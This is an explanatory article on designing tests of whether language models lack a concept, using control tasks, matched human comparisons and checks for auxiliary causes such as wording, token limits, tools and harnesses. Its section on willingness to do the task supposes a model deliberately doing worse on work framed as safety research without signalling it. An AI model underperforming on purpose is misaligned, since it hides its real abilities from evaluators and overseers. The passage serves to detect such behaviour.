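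Repeating a question has the same weakness. In the study by Halimeh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 failed on "waspbewwy" 100 times with reasoning off. Those failures were good evidence about the model in that setting, but 99 of them added almost no evidence about whether it lacked the concept. A tester with time for ten items should vary anything else that might cause failure, for example by mixing large pictures, small pictures and written descriptions.

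### Choosing the items

Each item needs a correct answer that the tester can establish independently, and wording that allows only that answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which described a steel beam under more load than it could bear. One of the quantities requested for such a beam does not exist, so the right response was "cannot solve". They computed each beam's collapse load with two separate methods, but they didn't specify which strength to use at a support where two sections of different strength met. Standard theory uses the weaker one. A model that used the stronger one would have concluded that 14 of the 20 overloaded beams could bear their loads.

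Yang and Wang then ran a version that stated the rule. Anthropic's Opus 5 still accepted 16 of the 20 impossible beams, so the ambiguity was not the main cause of its failures, which the original version alone could not have shown.

Pattern-finding puzzles are especially likely to be ambiguous. If "a d c b e" becomes "a b c d e", what should "m j k l i" become? Someone who sees sorting will answer "i j k l m". Someone who sees the second and fourth letters changing places will answer "m l k j i". Both have understood the example. The tester can add a second example that fits only one of the rules, or accept both answers.

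Two versions of a test item should differ only in the feature that matters. For the dots, that means moving one dot across the line and leaving the rest of the picture alone. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to whole tasks. They took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed a background rule in each to make what they call counterfactual tasks. For example, they asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, instead of base 10. A model that had learned a general method of addition should do about as well in both bases. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, usually did much worse on the changed versions.

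That comparison works only if the two versions are equally hard, and Wu and colleagues admit that they could not always arrange this. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. In another task, the model had to name a note from a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician would often recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, so a lower score might reflect the extra step.

### People and models under the same conditions

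Giving the task to people who have the concept is the most direct way to learn whether a system with the concept would pass. Their results are a useful guide only if the people and the models are tested under similar conditions. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen showed how much a difference in conditions can matter.

The test sentences put one clause inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." A reader has to connect "keys" with "are" and "man" with "holds", despite the other nouns in between. Earlier researchers had found that people handled such sentences more reliably than language models did. But the people had received instructions and training for the task, while the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some example sentences, which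 was much less help than the people had received. The models then outperformed the people and also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start of the experiment. If so, English speakers who presumably had the grammar were failing about half the time before they got used to the task. An untrained model's failure on the same sentences was therefore very weak evidence that it lacked the grammar.

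Conditions can match even when the procedures differ. For example, a child may need spoken instructions and a model a written prompt. Both should learn what the task is, see comparable examples and have a similar chance to work out the answer. The tester also has to check that the examples explain the task without revealing a shortcut to the answers.

### Control tasks and comprehension checks

A control task has the same auxiliary factors as the diagnostic task but does not require the concept. For the tiny picture, the tester could keep the curve and the twenty dots and ask which dot is closest to the curve. The model still has to detect the curve, read the labels and answer in the same form, but it does not need the concept of being enclosed.

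In the example above, five in nine systems with the concept could not see thin lines. If the model passes the control, it can probably see them. The chance that a system with the concept would fail the diagnostic task then falls from 60% back towards 10%, and a failure again raises the probability that the concept is absent to about 0.90. If the model fails the control, its failure on the diagnostic task is almost no evidence about whether it has the concept, because it would probably have failed either way.

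Wu and colleagues used a simpler control, which they call a counterfactual comprehension check, to test whether the model had understood the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, since a model that understands the rule will say that 20 follows 18. For chess with the knights and bishops swapped, they asked where those pieces start. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks, so it had not simply ignored the new rule.

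A comprehension check is weaker than a full control task because it leaves out some of the steps in the task. For example, naming the number after 18 in base 9 doesn't require adding two columns of digits and carrying between them. A model that passes this check but fails the addition task may lack a general concept of addition, or it may lose track of the carrying.

Yang and Wang used two kinds of control on recent models. When Opus 5 had to give a full answer, it rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible beams. Poor calculation of the collapse load was an unlikely cause, because Opus 5 calculated limits of this kind within the required precision in all ten separate questions, and it also solved all 20 possible beams.

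Opus 5 could recognise an impossible design, but often did not act on this when the prompt asked for a set of numbers. In a later experiment with 80 new beams and spinning disks, the researchers asked it only whether each could withstand the stated load or speed. It rejected all of the impossible designs and none of the possible ones, even though it had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for full answers. Using only the full-answer task could have led the researchers to conclude wrongly that Opus 5 lacked the concept, though accepting impossible designs is still a serious fault in a tool for engineers.

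### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a set of letter puzzles shows that language models cannot reason by analogy, and much of the argument is about which control to use. In these puzzles, called letter-string analogies, the solver sees how one string changes and makes the same change to another. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people answer that "p q r s" changes to "p q r t". The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised the puzzles to study analogy with as little background knowledge as possible.

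Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 university students. The puzzles used six kinds of change, including extending a sequence, replacing a letter with the next one and sorting. Some puzzles added a complication, such as reversing the order of the letters. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the students. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training for them.

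Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles online. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and changed the steps in the puzzles from one letter to two. GPT-3 was then right less than 10% of the time on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students still did well. On the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, GPT-3 did about as well as before, and neither requires the solver to supply a letter that isn't already in the string.

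Hodel and West also ran GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet with ordinary steps, as a comprehension check. They judged that it could process the new alphabet because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one kind of change. This threshold is low, because a model could lose two thirds of its accuracy and still pass, even though such a loss would suggest that it already had trouble with the new alphabet.

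Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version. They made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and made others from symbols such as punctuation marks. They tested 263 people and three GPT models. The table shows the share of correct answers across the ordinary and altered alphabets, by the number of complications in the puzzle.

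| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

The simplest puzzles are the most useful for showing that a model lacks the concept. On these, people's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became stranger, while the models' accuracy fell. People failed about 25% of the time, so if a system with the concept would fail about as often, the likelihood ratio for one failure could be as high as 4. On puzzles with three complications, people failed 74% of the time, so by the same reasoning the ratio cannot exceed 1.35. One failure on such a puzzle would raise an undecided tester's probability that the model lacks the concept from 0.5 to at most 0.57.

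People also saw a worked example with its solution, while the models' main prompt had none. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt based on the human instructions, including an example, but the models did no better, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gap.

Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by asking GPT-4 for the next or previous letter in the altered alphabet. It scored 100% on the next letter and between 97% and 100% on the previous one. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 understood the new alphabets but still could not apply the analogy to them.

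### Whether counting caused the failures

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed another cause. They argued that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in the list, which takes precise counting, and language models were known to count badly. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to.

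They used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet. Ninety-nine people solved puzzles with steps of one letter, and 97 others solved puzzles with steps of two. GPT-4 alone was right 21.7% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning without code helped somewhat, but left it well below people. When GPT-4 could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's, but fell to 22.5% when the researchers told that version not to use code. This control showed that running code made the difference, not some other feature of that version.

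The preprint of that reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) gives results by type of puzzle, which also fit the counting explanation. With code available, GPT-4 got 9 of 10 puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. It used code to measure the step only in the puzzle it got right, and in the other nine it wrongly assumed the step was one.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that a solver needs to know each letter's position in the alphabet. To replace a letter with the next one, a solver only needs to know which letter follows it. They think the puzzles are partly meant to test whether a solver understands "next" and "previous" in any ordered list. Code also converts an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, so the model no longer has to work with the new order directly. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve problems by restating them in familiar terms.

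Code did more than count in at least one case. In the full answer that Webb and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 used code to find the positions, stated in words that the last letter had moved by two, and then used code again to apply that rule and write out the result. The model identified the rule itself, which most people would call drawing the analogy. But its success doesn't show that counting was all it had lacked, because the code also applied the rule.

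The two groups asked GPT-4 different questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Lewis and Mitchell found that it could name the neighbouring letter almost every time. Webb and colleagues asked it for the interval between two letters that were at most two places apart, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. Finding the next letter requires moving one place along the list, while stating an interval requires comparing two positions and giving the direction. Guessing among the possible answers would be right about one time in five, so GPT-4 may also have misunderstood the question. Neither check tests everything a puzzle requires besides the analogy.

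Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, came closer to a suitable control. They gave simple puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Adults scored 0.88 to 0.91 on all three versions, and children 0.62 to 0.67. Claude 3.5's score fell from 0.68 with Latin letters to 0.46 with symbols, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.85 to 0.48.

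The researchers then asked the models for the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did well on this in all three alphabets, so trouble finding neighbouring letters doesn't explain the fall for that model. When another task tested each rule separately, all four models could still repeat letters or symbols correctly in the unfamiliar alphabets, which doesn't require knowing the order, but they had trouble with rules such as "two places later" in the list of symbols. This suggests that they could draw an analogy but had difficulty applying one to an unfamiliar order.

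The conditions differed here as well. The most worrying difference is that the models were limited to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to write out steps, while a child can point at the list and move a finger along it. The models also got a worked example that the children did not, and were given the Greek letters as words such as "alpha", while people saw the symbols.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

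In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave each of five newer models 600 of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two. GPT-5.4 ran at its high reasoning setting, and the others at their default settings.

| Model | Correct, steps of one | Correct, steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
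| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

For comparison, the people in Webb and colleagues' study were right 51.5% of the time with steps of two. GPT-5.4's scores refute the claim that no language model can solve these puzzles. However, the test used only one shuffled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so a new alphabet would make the result more convincing.

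We can't tell from the scores why earlier models failed, because counting and analogy may both have improved. Counting certainly has, as the letter-counting results of Halimeh and colleagues show. Long and colleagues ran no separate counting check, so we also can't tell from their study why GLM-5.3 did so badly with steps of two. It got 423 of the 600 puzzles wrong, but if it cannot step two places along a list, that one problem would explain most of those errors.

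Some of the answers scored as errors may be defensible. The models had particular trouble with puzzles that require repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle. In the preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code got all ten such puzzles wrong, but all ten answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Before treating the low scores as evidence of missing ability, a tester should check how many of the newer models' answers also follow a rule that fits the example.

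### A control that separates counting from analogy

To tell whether a model cannot count or cannot draw analogies, a tester needs one task that requires only the counting and another that requires only the analogy. The original puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n". In it, "x y l k" changes to "x y l b", and the model has to change "w b f z" in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is "w b f n".

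The control task gives the same alphabet and string but states the rule: "Replace the last letter of w b f z with the letter two places later." The model must still find z in the list, move two places and write out the whole string, but it no longer has to work out the rule from an example. The companion task keeps the example and prints each letter's position beside it, so that k is 4, b is 6, z is 8 and n is 10. The model has to infer the rule, but it doesn't have to count along the list.

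| Task | If the model cannot count | If the model cannot draw analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | Fails | Fails |
| Rule stated, positions not printed | Fails | Passes |
| Example given, positions printed | Passes | Fails |

Both explanations predict failure on the original puzzle, so it cannot distinguish them. The other two tasks can, if the prompt style, answer length and reasoning setting are the same for all three. People should also do all three tasks, to confirm that they are easy for someone with both abilities. If a model passes both new tasks but fails the original, it can count and draw analogies separately but has trouble doing them together. Claude 3.5's results in Stevenson and colleagues' study hint at this.

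Printing the positions does not answer Lewis and Mitchell's objection, because a model could then treat the puzzle as one about ordinary numbers. Treating it that way is acceptable if the concept is "finding a rule in one case and applying it to another", and the shuffled alphabet is then an auxiliary factor. If the concept includes understanding "next" in an order the model has never seen, the task with printed positions leaves out part of the concept. The tester has to settle this in the written definition before running the tasks.

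## Checking for other causes of failure

A model can fail a well-chosen task even though it has the concept. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf sort the auxiliary factors that can cause this into three kinds: task demands, limits on computation at answer time, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

A task demand is something a task requires besides the concept being tested, such as counting along a shuffled alphabet to solve an analogy. The same demand can be harder for some systems than for others, and people may hardly notice one that makes a model fail.

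Limits on computation arise because a language model does only so much processing for each token it produces. It cannot solve many problems that need a long series of steps if it must answer at once, but it may solve them if it can write out the steps first. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, by naming what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more repetitions, with nothing else changed, it favoured "glow sticks".

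Interference occurs when a model has learned a method that would solve the problem, but another process disrupts it. Researchers have seen this in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network could contain a general method for adding and still get new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its accuracy improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Testers usually have to look inside a model to detect interference, but they can detect task demands and computation limits by changing how they run a task.

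### The checks in working order

The checks below start with the input, because the other results are hard to interpret if the model never received the question properly.

| Possible cause | What to change | Points to this cause | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | Ask the model to reproduce the input, then supply it in another form | The model cannot reproduce the input but succeeds with the new form | It reproduces the input and fails with both forms |
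| Wording and answer format | Reword the question, offer a choice of answers, and reread the answers marked wrong | Success depends on the wording, format or marking | The model fails in every version |
| Reasoning budget | Try each reasoning setting | Accuracy rises with more reasoning | Accuracy stays low although the model reasons for longer |
| Answer length | Raise the output limit, or ask for a shorter answer to the same problem | Answers stop early, or short answers are right | Complete, short answers are also wrong |
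| Tools | Supply a tool that does only the auxiliary work | The model succeeds with the tool | It uses the tool correctly and still fails |
| Harness | Keep the model's notes and reasoning between requests | The model succeeds when it keeps them | It fails either way |
| Willingness | Keep the work the same and change its stated purpose | Success depends on the purpose | The model fails whatever the purpose |

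If two causes act together, removing only one may change nothing. A model that sees a picture poorly and has too little room to reason might fail until the tester fixes both. The tester can often save time by starting with every condition as favourable as possible. If the model still fails, the tester has evidence against all of these causes at once. If it succeeds, the tester can remove the favourable conditions one at a time to find which mattered.

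### Input encoding

If a task uses a drawing of a dot and a curve, the tester can ask the model to copy the drawing as a grid of characters. If the copied curve has a gap that the original doesn't, the model has misread the drawing, and its answer about the dot isn't evidence about whether it has the concept. The tester can then give the model a correct grid instead of the drawing, just as a tester might write out the letters of a word before asking a model to count them.

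The new form must not give away the answer. For example, a model without the concept could pass if the grid marked every enclosed cell in a different colour.

### Wording and answer format

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model knows about grammar. To find out whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model may assign "are" the higher probability and still answer the question wrongly, because answering also requires it to understand the question and report its own prediction.

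Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, including three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers matched their probabilities less well as the questions became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge.

The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that any failure by a language model is a failure of competence. A person who makes a grammatical slip can correct it given more time, but a model computes the same probabilities from the same text however long anyone waits. Hu and Levy replied that competence and performance can still be distinguished in models, because the probabilities reflect competence and the answers to prompts reflect performance. Katzir's point about time is also weaker now, since current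 models can use extra time to reason.

Hu and Frank made the same comparison on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and also compared writing an answer with choosing one. In one of their problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The researchers either asked the model to write the price of the coat or checked whether it gave the right answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting one, $3. The gap between the demanding and undemanding methods was wider in smaller models, and this difference was statistically significant for three of the four abilities they tested, though not for problems of this kind. They also tested two of the abilities in one model at ten points in its training. The undemanding methods revealed both abilities earlier, so a tester who used only the demanding ones would have concluded that the abilities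 appeared later than they did.

These models were small by today's standards, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate the gap in current models. The method is also often unavailable, because many companies don't release their models' probabilities. The usual substitute is multiple-choice questions, but these make lucky guesses more likely, and the options can contain hints.

Reading probabilities does not remove the effects of wording. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used this method to give 17 open models a false-belief test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. In each story, a character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it. The first character should look in the new place if they saw the move, or in the old place if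 they missed it. The stories ended with either "thinks the book is in the" or "goes to get the book from the", and the model's answer was whichever place it gave the higher probability.

The table is based on their results for three sizes of the OLMo 2 model at the end of its initial training. It shows how often each model chose the old place. A model that always tracked what the character had seen would choose it 100% of the time when the character missed the move and 0% when they saw it.

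| Model size | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model mostly chose the old place whether or not the character had seen the object move. It did so in 94% of the stories in which the character missed the move, where the old place was the right answer, and in 81% of those in which the character watched it, where the old place was wrong. A tester who used only the stories with a missed move would have concluded that the model understood false beliefs. With "goes to get", the model was right in only 54% of those stories, but its answers depended far more on what the character had seen.

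Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs, since a speaker who knows a belief is true would usually say "knows". To test this, they recorded how the internal activity of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model differed between the two wordings, then added that difference while the model processed other stories that used "goes to get". The model became more accurate on false-belief stories and less accurate on the others, as it would if "thinks" made it favour the old place. This looks like interference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say the pattern does not necessarily mean the models lack social reasoning, and they cite evidence that the verb affects people's answers similarly. A tester needs all four combinations in the table to separate the concept from the wording.

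A right answer can also be marked wrong by mistake. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) had three other language models judge 164 mathematics answers that an automatic marker had rejected. All three accepted 118 of them. The judges could make the same mistakes, but each correctly judged all 100 answers included as a check. A tester should read at least a sample of the failures before trying to explain them.

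### Reasoning budget

A tester should try several reasoning settings, because results from a single setting can be badly misleading, as they were when GPT-5.4 counted letters. If accuracy rises with the reasoning budget, a failure at a low setting is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. If accuracy stays flat, the tester should check that the model used the extra budget.

Reading a model's probabilities straight after a question gives it no chance to reason first. This may explain why, in the false-belief study, training for reasoning made models worse at the false-belief stories that used "goes to get". But *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models cope better than others with changes of wording in tests about other people's mental states. Both results could be right if reasoning models need to reason before they answer. A format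 that is undemanding for one kind of model may therefore put another kind at a disadvantage.

### Answer length

Developers and testers usually limit how many tokens a model may produce, and an answer that hits the limit can look like a wrong one. Yang and Hou gave models mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Of 450 answers from three Qwen models, 49 stopped before reaching a final answer, compared with only 5 of 300 from two DeepSeek models. When the limit was 8,192, none of the DeepSeek answers stopped early, and of the five that had been unfinished, three were right and two were wrong. Unfinished answers should therefore have their own category in the results, because nobody can tell in advance whether they would have been right.

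A long answer also gives a model more chances to slip. If each token is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability that all $T$ tokens are correct is $p^T$. For an accuracy of 0.9999 per token and an answer of 10,000 tokens, this gives

$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

A model that makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens on average would get a 10,000-token answer entirely right about 37% of the time. If its accuracy per token were 99.9%, the chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, so it overstates the chance of failure for models that check their work.

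### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

This calculation featured in a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models break down on large puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
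- **Checker Jumping:** Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over each other.
- **River Crossing:** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves against the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. All the reasoning models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to reason less, even though they had tokens left. Their results did not improve when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches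 may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025). "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Many people shared the comment as a serious rebuttal, but Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen describing it as intended to be "obvious satire". The Decoder reports that it was a joke filled with errors, and Marcus, who sides with the Apple researchers, says the same in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of its objections are nevertheless correct.

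Opus and Lawsen's main objection to the Tower of Hanoi results was that the models ran out of tokens. They estimated that a solution takes about $5(2^n - 1)^2$ tokens, as though the model had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every move, but the final answer needed only one list. At their figure of five tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 1,275 tokens, and a list exceeds the 64,000-token limit only from 14 disks. Their formula would also allow six disks within that limit, not the "7–8" they gave. Reasoning uses tokens too, so the true limit comes sooner than 14 disks. But Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper that the failures occurred well within the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

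Opus and Lawsen mentioned accumulated slips too, and other critics blamed randomness in how models choose tokens. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. It still failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with randomness on. The test rules out random choice as the main cause, but not slips in general, because the token the model rates most probable can also be wrong.

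But a constant rate of slips does not fit the results well. If a model made one wrong move in 40 on average, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. Errors must have become more frequent as the puzzles grew, perhaps because the model lost track of where the disks were.

The objection to River Crossing was sound. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles against them. Shojaee and colleagues leave these puzzles out of the revised version, but they describe the problem as a change in the puzzle's structure and do not say that no solution exists. They add that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

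Opus and Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They report very high accuracy but ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This task tests whether a model knows the procedure without requiring it to list all 32,767 moves. But programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online, so a model could reproduce one from memory. A correct program for a version with an unfamiliar extra rule would be better evidence that a model understands the procedure.

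Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. This is good evidence that the length of the answer was not the only cause of failure. However, the step-by-step version added a new difficulty, because the model had to work out what to do next from the middle of a solution.

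On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most of the puzzles that have a solution, including ones with 100 pairs and about 200 moves. These large puzzles are easier than they sound because, with four places in the boat, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor is separated from their agent. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and three places, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models failed at it.

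The part of the original finding that still holds is that several 2025 models could not reliably carry out a long procedure without help. This is evidence that they lack the concept if the concept includes carrying out the procedure. If the concept is the procedure itself, keeping track of the disks is an auxiliary factor, and the study did not separate it from knowledge of the procedure.

### Tools

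Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run code. They compare this to a mathematics exam where students must work by hand because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test their understanding. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that products such as ChatGPT come with a code interpreter, and asked why anyone should judge the model without it. The Decoder also reports Chan's argument that a model shows a functional understanding of the puzzle if it explains its approach and provides a working program.

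Someone deciding whether to use a product needs to know what the model can do with its tools, but someone testing for a concept needs to know which part of the work the tool did. In the Tower of Hanoi, a tool that only records where the disks are would spare the model from remembering their positions but leave it to choose the moves. If the model then succeeded, poor record-keeping would be a good explanation of its earlier failure. If the tool instead returned the next correct move, success would show nothing about the model's understanding.

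### Harness

A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes or memory, and collects its answers. The same model can score very differently with different harnesses, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores under two conditions. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other condition also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% under the first condition and 99.9% under the second.

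| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning kept and the setting at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels. A tester who ran only the standard harness at the low setting might have concluded that Astra cannot learn the rules of unfamiliar games. In the standard harness, the low setting also did worse than no reasoning, so a tester cannot assume that a little more reasoning always helps.

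ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it compares models from different companies under identical conditions, and expects a future general intelligence to manage with its own notes. That ability is reasonable to measure, but a low score may reflect poor note-taking. People remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, so the condition that kept the model's reasoning is closer to how people play.

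In another harness, Astra could also write and run code. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such tools.

### Willingness to do the task

Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may fail a mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark on its face. A model may likewise stop early or do less than it could. Opus and Lawsen quote an output from a Tower of Hanoi attempt that ends with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A tester can easily check for this by asking the model to continue.

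Some cases are harder to notice. Suppose a model does worse on a coding task when the prompt describes the task as safety research rather than ordinary product work, and the model gives no sign that it is holding back. A tester who saw only the safety version would probably conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Changing a task's stated purpose can show whether a model is holding back because of that purpose, but only if the task itself stays the same. If a model answers questions about dots and curves equally badly whether it is told they come from a children's puzzle book or a safety test, it is probably not holding back because of the purpose. The tester should also tell the model that it may refuse openly, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

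### Excuses without end

No list of checks can rule out every other cause of failure, because someone defending the model can always suggest another. So, as with the letter-counting error, an explanation should count only if it predicts which change will make the model succeed again.

In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, one explanation for the River Crossing failures was that some of the puzzles were impossible. If so, models should do well on the possible ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did. Another explanation was that models failed Tower of Hanoi because of the length of the answer. Asking for a few moves at a time should then have helped, but the same model still failed at about eight disks.

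The prediction should also include what will not improve. If thin lines are the problem, thicker lines should improve the model's answers to every question about the picture, including which dot is closest to the curve. If only its answers about enclosure improve, the thicker lines may have introduced a hint.

When a tester tries many changes, one of them may appear to work by luck. Suppose the task is to name which one of twenty dots is inside a curve. A model that guesses is right 5% of the time, so if the tester tries seven changes with one item each, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. Any change that seems to work therefore needs a second trial on several new items. If it works again, the original failure no longer supports the claim that the model lacks the concept. If every proposed change fails on tasks that people with the concept find easy, the claim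 becomes more probable with each failure, though someone could still think of another possible cause.

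## Using errors, stated rules and internal evidence

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions about dots and curves correctly. One has the concept of enclosure but makes random errors on one drawing in five. The other answers "inside" whenever the dot is near the centre. The second model still gets 80 right because most inside dots are near the centre and most outside dots are near the edge.

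| Drawings | Number | Right answers, concept with random slips | Right answers, "near the centre" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot inside, near the centre | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Dot outside, near the edge | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Dot inside, near the edge | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Dot outside, near the centre | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

A tester can't tell these models apart from their total scores, but can from their answers on the 20 drawings in which the dot's position is misleading. A model that made random errors on one drawing in five would have almost no chance of getting all 20 wrong.

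### Signature testing

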